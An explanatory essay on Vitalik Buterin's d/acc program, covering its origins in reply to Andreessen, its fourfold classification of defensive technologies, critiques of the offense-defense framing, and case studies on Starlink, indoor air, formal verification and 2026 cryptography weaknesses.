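# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc and its classification of defensive technologies

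## The 2023 essay and its case for favoring defense

d/acc is a program for steering technology that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in November 2023. Its central advice is to speed up technologies that make protecting against an attack easier than carrying one out, and to prefer those that do so without giving more power to a central authority. "Acc" is short for acceleration. The "d" stands at once for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Buterin sorts defensive technology into four kinds: physical protection at large scale, protection against disease, computer security, and protection against deception.

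A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no bank or company has to run it. Buterin created Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain, at 19. Roberts (2023) described how Buterin's influence as a writer had spread from cryptocurrency to the governance of technology and society in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*.

### What prompted the essay

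Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) on 27 November 2023, mainly in reply to *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) had published six weeks earlier. Andreessen argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that markets and invention feed each other in an upward spiral, which he called a "techno-capital machine". He held that any slowing of AI causes preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names for what he saw as a sixty-year campaign against technology.

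The first two "patron saints" on Andreessen's list are accounts from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants all technological progress, including AI, to go faster. Buterin sympathized with much of this, and thought, for instance, that the US Food and Drug Administration was far too slow to approve drugs. He was more doubtful about the movement's enthusiasm for weapons. American arms were helping Ukraine defend itself in 2023, but he argued that supporting military technology in general meant betting that the strongest technological power would reliably be in the right, both then and in the future.

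The essay's other prompt was the attempt that same November by the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board refused to explain why until employees threatened to quit en masse. It existed partly to stop the company from taking dangerous risks for profit. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin called this arrangement well-intentioned but, judging by that month's events, an abject failure, because it had put power in "undemocratic and unaccountable" hands. He saw the same flaw in many plans for making AI safe, which give a few people extreme power, out of public view, and hope they use it well.

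### Delay, direction and the AI exception

Buterin starts *My techno-optimism* on the accelerationists' side, and his main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the past century. Both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, all much smaller than the long-term rise. He concludes that delaying progress by even a decade does enormous harm, and that departing from open enthusiasm for it requires a strong reason.

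Buterin disagreed with Andreessen about what produces good outcomes, arguing that the profit motive alone will not move technology in the right direction. New technology often fixes problems that older technology caused, but in his account people have to decide to fix them. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades in which concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research.

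The essay sums this up in a set of cartoons, which Buterin explained in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that runs a podcast. In the accelerationist picture, a bear chases a boy down a single road toward a bright castle, so the only mistake is to slow down. In the anti-technology picture, the good place lies behind and the road ahead leads somewhere dark. Buterin's own version keeps the bear but splits the road into a good branch and a bad one, so it is dangerous both to stand still and to run without looking where each branch leads.

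Buterin thought the choice of which technologies to pursue matters most for AI. He put AI in a small class with humans overtaking monkeys and multicellular life overtaking single cells, because it may become a mind more capable than ours. People who dismiss the worries tend to compare it instead to the printing press and the telephone, inventions that upset the old order and whose critics proved wrong. The dangers he drew from his comparison include extinction and a tyranny that never ends. Old empires had limits because a distant ruler could not reach or watch everyone. Modern transport has made people easier to reach, and AI that can sift surveillance data may make it possible to watch them all.

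The essay drew an unusual readership because it took both dangers seriously. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account devoted to AI catastrophe had shared with approval. He also put to Buterin the cynical explanation that everyone liked the essay because it took no side on whether to slow AI down. Buterin answered that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could do more good by telling people who want to build things which things to build. That focus seems reasonable, but it left the disputed question of how fast AI should advance largely unanswered in 2023.

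### From easy defense to free government

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack in a given domain compared with how easy it is to defend. Technology shifts this balance. For example, cheap DNA synthesis makes a dangerous virus easier to build, while quick vaccines and clean indoor air make one easier to withstand. Buterin uses "attack" for any act against other people's interests that they feel they must respond to, including scams and spam as well as invasions.

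Few would dispute that where defense is easy, fewer people die, attackers destroy less, and everyone spends less time on conflict. Buterin's more distinctive claim is political, and he explained its mechanism in *d/acc*, a follow-up published on 5 January 2025. Where defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all, and eventually rule by the strongest. People who cannot protect themselves need a protector, who is then hard to remove. If defense is easy, small communities can look after themselves, so decentralized and liberal governments have a better chance of surviving.

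Buterin's examples in *My techno-optimism* come from geography. Switzerland leaves much power with its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he credits its survival to clever politics and mountains. Mountains also sheltered the anarchist societies of Zomia, the Southeast Asian highlands that the anthropologist James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. His example of terrain that favors attackers is the open Eurasian steppe, which is easy to ride across. He also cites island states, where water hinders invaders but helps trade.

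This is weak evidence for a general law. The cases are few, Buterin chose them to illustrate the point, and they concern terrain, which nobody controls the way someone controls a machine. Medieval Europe is a counterexample, because castles were excellent for defense but served lords who ruled over peasants. Buterin accepts this in *d/acc*, where he says he wants the kind of defense found in Switzerland and Zomia, not the kind that feudal lords had. Easy defense therefore helps freedom only if ordinary people or small communities hold the means of it, which is why the argument needs the "decentralized" in d/acc.

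Buterin also argues for defense because punishing people fairly is difficult. He had advised Gitcoin, which distributes grants to projects in the Ethereum community by quadratic funding, a matching scheme that gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their gifts. When some Twitter influencers collected large sums in one round, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share. Many participants hated the idea. He saw this as a small example of how groups without a central authority are fairly good at rewarding what they like but bad at responding to harm, tending toward mob justice or handing the decision to a board.

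Free societies often tolerate what offends them, but they can't do the same with a virus or a thief. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin argues that defensive technology gives them another option. He says that a more secure internet reduces the need to invade people's privacy to catch each hacker, better tools for blocking accounts and spotting scams reduce conflict over censorship, and faster vaccines give less reason to go after individuals for spreading disease. He concedes that this approach does not work everywhere, since nobody wants a world in which everyone wears body armor.

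Covid complicates the use of vaccines as an example of a defense that replaces coercion. Developers had powerful vaccines within a year, but some governments then made vaccination compulsory. Buterin responds by favoring defenses that nobody has to be forced to use, such as filtered air in buildings and vaccines that people can give themselves as a nasal spray. This considerably narrows the claim to defenses that work in the background or that people want anyway.

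### The older idea behind d/acc

Buterin called d/acc a rebranding of differential technology development, an idea from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 to describe slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards posed by other technologies.

Buterin cites *Differential technology development* (2022), an Oxford paper by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues that explains the idea. They begin with clean energy, where governments reduce a risk by changing which technology matures first. They propose doing the same across a whole portfolio of technologies, by delaying or halting those that raise a risk and advancing those that lower it. This requires some ability to foresee a technology's effects and to change its timing, and they find that both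 are sometimes possible. The team later published a peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), which uses a different name for the idea.

One of the paper's authors, Anders Sandberg, went into more detail in a related chapter. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, separates three ways of lowering a risk:

- A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, as carbon capture does to a coal plant.
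- A defensive technology leaves it alone and limits the damage, for which his example is the seat belt.
- A substitute does the same job with less danger, as solar power does for fossil fuels.

Buterin's "defense" is looser than Sandberg's and takes in some of the others.

Sandberg also gives a reason to put more effort into speeding up protective technologies than into slowing down dangerous ones. Stopping a technology requires everyone who could build it to hold back, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one will misjudge the danger and go ahead. Having more potential funders makes a protective technology more likely to be developed, since one willing funder may be enough. He expects the approach to work least well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict.

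Buterin adds a view about who should control the defenses. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that Bostrom's original list of technologies to accelerate included surveillance, on the ground that it makes necessary rules easier to enforce. A program concerned only with reducing risk can accept that reasoning, but d/acc cannot, at least when a central authority conducts the surveillance.

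Buterin offered some evidence that others share this preference. He had asked his followers on three platforms whether they would rather see a highly advanced AI monopolized by one group or delayed by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen (2023) objected in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are likely to dislike central control already, so the polls are weak evidence of public opinion. Buterin made a stronger argument in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said many people might accept their own government running the world, but far fewer would accept a major government picked at random. On that view, distrust of central power is a normal attitude between states rather than a peculiarity of libertarians.

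### Dropping one part at a time

In *d/acc* Buterin tested the combination by removing one component at a time and asking what goes wrong.

Without the preference for defense, d/acc would be a decentralized e/acc in which everyone builds whatever they like and nobody is in charge. Buterin thinks this may prevent a dictatorship by the particular group one fears. But in a world where attack is easy, it does nothing about the constant risk of a catastrophe or of a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. It also has no good answer if AIs as a group come to overpower humans as a group.

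Without decentralization, safety comes from central control. Buterin's extreme example is a scenario in which everyone wears a tag that streams video and audio for machines to analyze. He objects that the central authority is often the source of the danger, and cites Covid as evidence. He says that research funded by major governments may have caused the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge airborne spread, and that mandates produced a lasting backlash. He does not establish the first claim. The delay over airborne spread illustrates his point better, because a single authority's mistake could mislead many countries at once.

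Without acceleration, d/acc would combine decentralized defense with an attempt to slow technology or the economy. Buterin objects to this partly because people would lose benefits. He also thinks restraint is unstable, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He accepts that it can work for a time, citing the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, but says it cannot work forever.

Restraint has worked more often than Buterin's claim suggests. Nielsen notes that people have given up asbestos and ozone-destroying chemicals even though they were profitable. Sandberg reviews many attempted bans and finds that none held completely but several largely did, including a treaty against blinding lasers adopted before any army had used them. Bans worked best when the technology needed large, visible facilities or when few people wanted it. They worked worst when it was cheap, easy to hide and in demand,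 and Buterin's claim is most convincing for technologies of that kind.

Acceleration also needs funding, and Nielsen found the 2023 essay incomplete on this point. Safety is largely a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. He observed that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin had urged developers to build profitable things that help humanity, but Nielsen doubted that an appeal to values would be enough without some change to the market.

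Defensive technology has attracted some commercial interest. In 2024 the startup incubator Entrepreneur First opened a program for it, covering twelve weeks of living expenses in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. But in *d/acc* Buterin largely accepted that funding is difficult, and added that d/acc makes it harder because avoiding central points of control rules out many ordinary business models. He noted that the leading projects in most of d/acc's fields were still proprietary. He proposed better ways of funding public goods, including quadratic funding, which he admits can turn into a popularity contest. In a newer design, deep funding, human jurors compare small samples of projects, and competing AI models extend their judgments to the rest. He presented it as his latest attempt at the problem and expected many more to follow.

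## How the classification works and where it strains

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin classifies defensive technologies by asking two questions, the second of which depends on the answer to the first. The first is whether a technology protects the world of atoms (people and physical things) or the world of bits (computers and information).

- **Atoms:** The next question is about size. Protection against microscopic threats is bio defense, which today mostly means defense against disease and may later cover nanotechnology. Protection against anything larger is macro-physical defense. This includes what people usually mean by "defense" as well as infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis.
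- **Bits:** The next question is how hard it is, in principle, to agree on who the attacker is. Where agreement is easy, Buterin calls the protection cyber defense. Where it is harder, he calls it info defense.

Four threats illustrate the classification. Protecting a cryptocurrency wallet from a thief is cyber defense, because the wallet consists of bits and nearly everyone agrees that the thief is in the wrong, even without knowing who the thief is. Tools against a misleading post are info defense, because the post also consists of bits, but its author may sincerely believe it and readers may dispute that it misleads anyone. An air filter is bio defense because an airborne virus is physical and microscopic. Local food and power that make up for a severed supply line are macro-physical defense because the line is physical and large. This holds whether a navy or a storm cut the line, since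 Buterin counts some protection from nature as defense.

The four kinds form a branching tree rather than a two-by-two grid, because the second question is different on each side. Bio defense and cyber defense, for example, have no answer in common. The classification also leaves out the question of who the attacker is in a physical conflict. The answer is often disputed, since both sides in a war commonly claim to be defending themselves.

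Agreement matters in the world of bits because it affects how a defense can work. Software can keep out a thief with a fixed rule, such as requiring the right key, but no fixed rule identifies a falsehood or a fraudulent investment. Buterin therefore considers info defense inherently more collective, since it has to draw on the judgment of a large group of people.

The questions sort threats more neatly than they sort technologies. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. An update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus, prediction markets (where people bet on future events) estimate how far it will spread, and cryptography keeps the testers' data private. This response to a single disease combines bio, info and cyber defense. Buterin also points out that much biotechnology depends on people sharing personal data, which many will do only if they trust that nobody can use it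 for another purpose.

### Borderline technologies

Buterin raises several hard cases himself, including wallet software that warns users before they send money to a swindler. He places it in info defense but calls it "an intermediate case", because people disagree more about what counts as a scam than about hacking, though less than about controversial social events. Agreement is evidently a matter of degree, so someone has to choose where cyber defense ends and info defense begins. Buterin wants wallets or even browsers to include scam protection by default. Few people would object if it blocked a known thief, but blocking dubious investments would give whoever keeps the blocklist some power over other people's money.

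Pol.is, an online tool that helps people who disagree about a lot find points of agreement, is another hard case because there is no obvious attacker to defend against. Buterin describes defense as protecting well-meaning people from ill-intentioned ones, or sometimes from nature, whereas pol.is helps well-meaning people reach a consensus. He concedes in *My techno-optimism* that critics could fairly accuse him of "shoehorning" such tools into the scheme, and suggests "democracy acceleration" as a better description.

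Nuclear power is hard to classify even before the two questions apply, since they cover only technologies that already count as defensive. Buterin considers nuclear weapons offense-favoring, but nuclear power neutral between offense and defense and good for human flourishing. The "neutral" label is open to dispute because a civilian nuclear program can bring a country closer to a bomb, while reactors that replace coal plants reduce the danger from climate change. People will classify nuclear power differently depending on which danger they consider greater.

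Military hardware is even harder to classify. Buterin lists missile interceptors under macro-physical defense, but a weapon can also serve a defender by destroying things. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he noted that Ukraine, without a navy, had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. He saw some appeal in making every island impossible to attack. But he warned that weapons easily have unintended consequences, and that someone who starts building them because of Ukraine may find a completely different war under way a year later, as in Gaza. This is partly why he puts more weight on tools that help people live without long supply chains. He thinks those tools have little use in an attack.

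### The survive/thrive axis

Buterin returned to the tools that fit badly in *d/acc*. He thought the 2023 essay contained a positive vision, in its hopes for people working closely with advanced AI and its praise for tools like pol.is, but both seemed to him disconnected from the argument for defense. He therefore added an axis from "survive" to "thrive" across all the domains. Technologies at the survive end protect people, and those at the thrive end help them improve their lives once they are safe.

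This gives pol.is a place at the thrive end. Buterin pairs it with Community Notes, the system on the social network X that adds context to misleading posts. He says very similar ideas motivate both, but Community Notes has to work in a highly adversarial setting, while pol.is is for reasonably cooperative people. Nuclear power would presumably go at the thrive end too, although Buterin does not say so.

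Many of Buterin's other examples serve both survival and flourishing. Solar panels and batteries support clean economic growth and keep a home running when the grid fails. Prediction markets are useful whether or not people cooperate. Research on how viruses persist in the body may help patients with Long Covid, and he thinks it may also matter for aging if viral persistence turns out to cause Alzheimer's disease. He concludes that the science behind survival is closely related to the science behind flourishing. His examples support this, though he did not look for cases where the two compete for money or attention.

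The new survive/thrive axis makes the scheme less selective. Crossing it with the four kinds gives eight boxes, which the online book *Technological Metamodernism* fills in in a chapter also titled *d/acc*. Its physical/thrive box includes better transport and more beautiful housing, and its bio/thrive box includes longevity research and mental health care. It is hard to think of a useful technology that would not fit in one of the boxes. The chapter warns that d/acc can become a Rorschach test, in which people see whatever technologies they already prefer. Others have nevertheless adopted the axis. Owocki's *d/acc Market Map*, for example, charts projects in the field by atoms or bits and by survive or thrive.

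### Defending what, and for whom?

A blog post, *Beyond Defensive Technology*, criticizes Buterin for classifying technologies by "whether things are big or not". The criticism is unfair to the digital half of his scheme, but the post offers an interesting alternative that groups technologies by how they keep a situation stable. "Securing" technologies make sure things happen as people intend, as encryption does for a private message. "Assuring" technologies, such as pandemic forecasting, reduce uncertainty about what is coming. "Insuring" technologies, such as sprinklers and emergency stockpiles, limit the damage or speed up recovery. This grouping can reveal gaps that Buterin's categories hide. For example, a city that detects diseases early but has no stock of masks has some bio defense but little ability to act on the warning.

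More broadly, the post argues that defensive technology preserves the status quo, which may not deserve preserving. Its example is research that makes AI models harder to trick into misbehaving. This protects the public from criminals, but it could also help a dictator who uses AI models to monitor citizens and delete their opinions, because the citizens could no longer trick the models either. D/acc partly answers this objection by favoring only defenses that do not give more power to a central authority. That rules out building the dictator's system, but it does not stop the dictator from using research that someone else published for good reasons.

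Nielsen doubted that simple tests could identify defensive technologies. One such test would call a technology offensive if one group can use it to kill people in another, and defensive if it can save lives. But a group that withholds a vaccine can cause deaths, and nobody would call the vaccine offensive. Countries with nuclear weapons have often described them as defensive. He thought it was often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, but found that tricky too, because people who spread misinformation may sincerely believe they are helping.

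The problem is worst for dual-use technologies, which serve harmful and protective purposes alike. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that advanced AI is generally of this kind, and that whether it helps attackers or defenders is not an intrinsic property of the technology. They identify six factors that tip the outcome:

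- what the system can do, and how well
- who can use it, and how much control they have over it
- how easily people can modify it or transfer its abilities to another system
- how its developer releases it, and how widely it spreads
- what safeguards and monitoring it has
- the political and legal setting

Their worked example is disinformation. A model with deep medical knowledge can write false health advice that convinces even professionals, and the same knowledge can help catch subtle errors in other people's advice. If anyone can modify the model, propagandists can strip out its safeguards, but defenders can quickly adapt it to recognize new tricks. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for suspicious use. In a tense election, foreign governments have more reason to use such a model to make fake videos.

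Corsi and colleagues think attackers often start with an advantage, because attackers need only exploit an existing weakness, whereas defenders have to coordinate and keep adapting. Their analysis is conceptual and they measure none of the six factors, so they cannot settle which side a particular model helps more. Their analysis does expose a difficulty for d/acc, because they identify tight control over access as one of the most effective ways to limit harm, and that control usually sits with the kind of central authority that Buterin wants to avoid empowering.

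Buterin anticipated the general objection. In *My techno-optimism* he compares "defense" to "freedom", an idea people keep even though they argue over whether high taxes reduce it or a welfare state increases it. He thinks ambiguous cases help clarify a principle rather than refute it, and he accepts that a technology's role may change over time. In *d/acc* he describes the goal as tools that are "naturally more effective" for building and protecting than for destroying. This is a better test than asking whether any misuse is possible, and air filters pass it easily. But the reply works less well for AI, which is hard to classify and central to Buterin's concerns.

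### Does technology really shift the balance?

Even if people agree on labels, d/acc depends on new technology changing how well defenders do. History gives some reason to doubt that it does. Computing power has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen enormously without a visible surge in biological attacks. Armies have gone from pikes to bombers since 1400, but estimates of the share of people killed in war over that period fluctuate widely and show no clear long-run trend.

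One possible explanation is that most attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the captured land, and a hacker needs secure computers, so a technology that makes one task easier may not favor either side overall. Defenders also adapt. Accurate rifles made it easier to shoot a president from a distance, and bodyguards responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. People also spend more to protect more valuable targets. If these effects are strong, dangerous inventions are less alarming than they look, but defensive inventions will also achieve less than Buterin hopes.

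This argument has several problems. Deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance, because strong defenses can prolong a war and make it bloodier, as the trenches of the First World War did. Technology has also changed particular contests. Cannons made castles obsolete, and machine guns and barbed wire held off infantry until tanks arrived. Even if the balance between states stays level, it can shift toward individuals, since one person with a modern weapon can kill far more people than one with a sword.

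Timing also matters, because a people wiped out by an invader gains nothing if the balance recovers a century later. Adaptation requires both time and an affordable countermeasure, and a fast-spreading engineered virus might allow neither. The record is therefore weak evidence that defensive technology is useless, and better evidence that the results of a conflict can't be predicted from the technology alone.

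A more fundamental criticism is that there is no single offense-defense balance to shift. It comes from security studies, where the idea of such a balance originated. One common definition compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what the defender must spend to prevent it. That ratio depends on who is fighting, over what and where, and it can change when the same two countries swap roles.

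Suppose a mountainous country borders an exposed coastal one. The coastal country must spend $2 on attack to overcome each $1 its neighbor spends on defense, but $8 on defense to stop each $1 its neighbor spends on attack, so its money goes further on attack. The same is true for the mountainous country, because $1 of defense offsets only $2 of its neighbor's spending, while $1 of attack offsets $8. Both countries therefore have a reason to build offensive forces, even though the mountainous one is easy to defend.

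Mountains may protect a peaceful country like Switzerland, Buterin's example, but secure borders can also make aggression safer. *Beyond Defensive Technology* makes a similar point about bunkers, whose owners may become more willing to start a war. Missile defenses can have the same effect if they would protect a country from retaliation after it strikes first. A government could even use a vaccine to help it attack, by secretly immunizing its own population before releasing a virus. Buterin's preference for open-source vaccines reduces this risk, because a vaccine that every country can make gives no country that advantage. In general, a defense is less likely to encourage aggression if potential victims have it too.

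### Can strong defenses make up for weak ones?

The computer scientist Wei Dai accepted Buterin's framing but thought that AI would probably favor offense. Rob Wiblin put the argument to Buterin in the 80,000 Hours interview. The argument is that AI may greatly speed up research in every field at once, and if even one field favors attackers strongly enough, that could cause human extinction, however well defense does in the others.

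Buterin replied that fields favoring defense can compensate for one that favors offense. Cannons defeated castles, but he thought it unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more now than a thousand years ago. He also argued that defense might do reasonably well in the end, but that rapid advances along the way can both upset the arrangements that keep the peace and tempt people to take advantage. He allowed that specific sectors might also have to slow down.

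Compensation is most convincing when an attack has several steps and defenders can block one of them. Buterin's example is that fixing cybersecurity would rule out disasters in which an AI has to hack something. It would not stop a person who makes a virus by hand. Nielsen worried about a more extreme possibility he calls "recipes for ruin", which are technologies that could threaten civilization and are trivial to make once someone knows how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if some do, he considers it a good start that leaves out the main long-run problem, because the only sensible protection may be never to discover them.

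## The four kinds of defense and how they have fared

### Macro-physical: living without supply lines

Buterin calls resilient infrastructure the most underrated defensive technology at large scale, ahead of missile interceptors. In *My techno-optimism*, he argues that in a nuclear war, broken supply chains would probably kill more people than the blasts and initial radiation. A town that makes some of its own power and food and can stay online has a better chance of surviving the months that follow. He also counts space settlement as resilient infrastructure, because ways of living self-sufficiently on other planets could help people on a damaged Earth.

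Feeding people after a nuclear war may be harder than this suggests. In 2022, Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, mainly because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Local farms would fail along with distant ones, so a region would also need stored food or crops that tolerate cold and dim light.

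Buterin's example of infrastructure that already works is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. A user needs only a small dish and power, because the signal goes up to satellites and can come down at a ground station in another country. Destroying local cables and phone masts therefore doesn't cut the connection. In 2023, Buterin credited Starlink with playing a crucial part in keeping Ukraine online during the war.

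Starlink's weakness is that one company, SpaceX, runs the whole network. On 24 July 2025 a software failure took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the service had failed along the entire front. Reuters reported that same month that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in 2022. SpaceX disputed the report. Starlink is good evidence that satellites can replace infrastructure wrecked by Russian missiles, but by Buterin's standard it is only a partial success because it leaves Ukrainians dependent on SpaceX. Solar panels and batteries do better on this test if they can run without an internet connection, because the manufacturer then can't switch them off remotely.

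### Bio: clean air, early warning and open vaccines

Buterin expects more pandemics because cities are getting denser, people fly more, factory farms breed new strains of influenza, and biotechnology makes dangerous viruses easier to build. He noted in 2023 that a person could design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and receive it within five days. An engineered virus is also hard to trace to its maker. The threat of retaliation, which helps deter nuclear attack, is therefore a weak deterrent here, which makes protection more important.

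In 2021 Buterin received a large windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, which he used to fund two organizations working in this area. CryptoRelief responded to Covid in India and later built up medical research there. Balvi funds long-shot projects against Covid and other airborne diseases, on condition that their results are open source. Its model is the 19th-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning everyone's water. Its grants have covered air filtering and air-quality monitoring in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, research on germ-killing light, cheap rapid tests, masks, Long Covid research, and vaccine projects such as RaDVaC and PopVax.

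Filtering works by diluting what people breathe. If the air in a room mixes well, the concentration of virus settles at

C = q / (λV)

where q is the amount of virus that infected people exhale per hour, V is the volume of the room, and λ is the number of times per hour that ventilation and filters replace or clean a roomful of air. Raising λ from 2 to 6 cuts the concentration to a third. Halving it again takes 12 air changes, so each further gain costs more. Filters need no knowledge of the particular virus and no cooperation from the people in the room, but they do little for someone whose neighbor coughs in their face.

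Far-ultraviolet light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometers damages microbes but hardly penetrates human skin, so lamps can run while people are present. In a 2022 study in *Scientific Reports*, Eadie and colleagues continuously sprayed bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that the lamps reduced the airborne bacteria by about 98%. Ventilation alone would have needed 184 air changes per hour to achieve the same reduction.

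Preventing infections is harder than killing airborne bacteria in a chamber. Shoubridge and colleagues ran a randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet units in four Australian care homes, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025. They alternated which zones of each home had the units on. Respiratory infections were about 9% less common with the treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. Residents can catch a virus at close range or in an untreated room, so a few units may not be enough. The result doesn't refute Buterin's hope of buildings that are hardened throughout, but no trial has yet shown that such buildings would stop an epidemic.

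Early detection is meant to give people more time to respond. EPIWATCH, another Balvi grantee, searches openly available data for signs of an outbreak, and Buterin also favors testing wastewater for pathogens. He wants people everywhere to have a vaccine or other preventive drug less than a month after a pandemic starts.

Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of receiving the genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December, after trials and a manufacturing effort. Publishing a design lets more laboratories make and check a vaccine, but the vaccine still needs testing, which took up most of that year. In *d/acc* Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and growing recognition of the value of clean indoor air, but gave no measurements of either.

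### How the 2042 outbreak could shrink

In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that several modest defenses together contain. Most buildings already run air filters. People put on a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus nearby, and stay home if they test positive. Buterin supposes that 60% of people do this, which brings the number of people each case infects below 1. He gives no other figures, so the remaining numbers here are illustrative.

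Suppose each case would infect 3 others if nobody did anything, and filtering cuts this by 40%:

3 × (1 − 0.40) = 1.8

If 60% of people then take precautions that are 80% effective, transmission falls by a further 48%:

1.8 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.80) = 1.8 × 0.52 ≈ 0.94

Each round of infection is now slightly smaller than the last, so the outbreak shrinks. With only one of the two defenses it would keep growing, because filtering alone leaves the figure at 1.8 and precautions alone leave it at 1.56.

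The margin is thin, because if 50% of people took precautions instead of 60%, each case would infect 1.08 others and the outbreak would grow. A figure of 0.94 is also too high for the pandemic to disappear within two months, as it does in Buterin's example. If one round of infection takes five days, two months allow twelve rounds, which would cut new cases by only a little over half. Going from 10,000 new cases per round to one in that time would require each case to infect fewer than 0.5 others. The example supports his claim that partial compliance can be enough to make an epidemic shrink, but ending one quickly would take better filters, more cooperation or the vaccine.

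### Cyber: proofs and sandboxes

Buterin thinks computer security is bad but better than its reputation. His evidence is that anyone who could hack into people's cryptocurrency wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of this money has remained safe for over a decade. He credits recent improvements partly to secure chips in phones and partly to sandboxing, which confines programs so that malicious ones can do little damage. A web page, for example, cannot read arbitrary files on the computer that displays it.

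His greatest hope is formal verification. A programmer states in precise logical terms what a piece of code must do, for instance that no sequence of transactions can create money from nothing. Someone then writes a proof that the code satisfies this statement for every possible input, and a small, well-tested program checks each step. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Such proofs used to be too laborious for most software, but AI can now write many of them. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects a faulty proof.

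In a post on 18 May 2026, Buterin disagreed with the many people who had concluded from AI's skill at finding bugs that secure code would become impossible. *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026) describes his view that AI-assisted verification will become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he proposed that developers verify only a small, highly secure core and keep the less important code around it in sandboxes.

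This gives defenders an advantage, because no amount of computing power lets an attacker find a bug that a proof has ruled out. But the proof covers only what the programmer thought to specify, and a sandbox is itself software that may have security flaws.

### Cyber: the trouble with the mathematics

Zero-knowledge proofs are Buterin's main example of security without surveillance. They let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. For instance, a passport contains a government's digital signature, so its owner can prove they hold a valid passport from a given country without showing which citizen they are. A website could use this to admit each person only once, keeping out spammers without learning anybody's name. In 2023, thousands of people at Devconnect, an Ethereum conference, used an application called Zupass to prove in a similar way that they had tickets.

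In 2026 attackers found the weak points around such proofs. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* describes the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge systems. In one, well-meaning hackers rescued about $1.5 million before thieves could take it, and in the other, someone drained 5 ether, Ethereum's currency. Both systems used Groth16, a type of proof that needs a one-time setup involving secret numbers. Anyone who knows those numbers can forge proofs, so the people running the setup must destroy them. Neither system's developers had finished the setup correctly. Security auditors usually treat this step as outside their job, but zkSecurity found that a very simple prompt to an AI model catches the mistake immediately, so using AI would have helped the defenders here.

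Most cryptography relies on the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. Formal verification can prove that code carries out a cryptographic method correctly, but it can't prove that assumption. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said in a joint statement published by the National Security Agency that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades.

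Anthropic (2026) gave more detail on 5 December in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, because these newer methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematical problems. Both companies had expected to move their own systems to these standards in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, said it remained confident in them. Defenders therefore have a replacement ready, though installing it across the internet is a huge job. Eight large technology companies endorsed the faster timetable in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

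Neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected methods, but on 6 December the Ethereum Foundation warned people to treat BN254, an elliptic curve used in many zero-knowledge systems, as insecure. An elliptic curve is a mathematical structure on which combining points is easy but working backward should be very hard. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the foundation considered BN254 vulnerable to today's computers but said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe. The foundation urged users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the link between the sender and receiver of a payment, to withdraw their money.

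Tornado Cash's original contracts show a drawback of decentralization. Its developers made the code impossible to change so that no company or government could interfere with it. As a result, nobody can replace the elliptic curve the contracts rely on if it becomes insecure, and each user has to withdraw their own funds in time.

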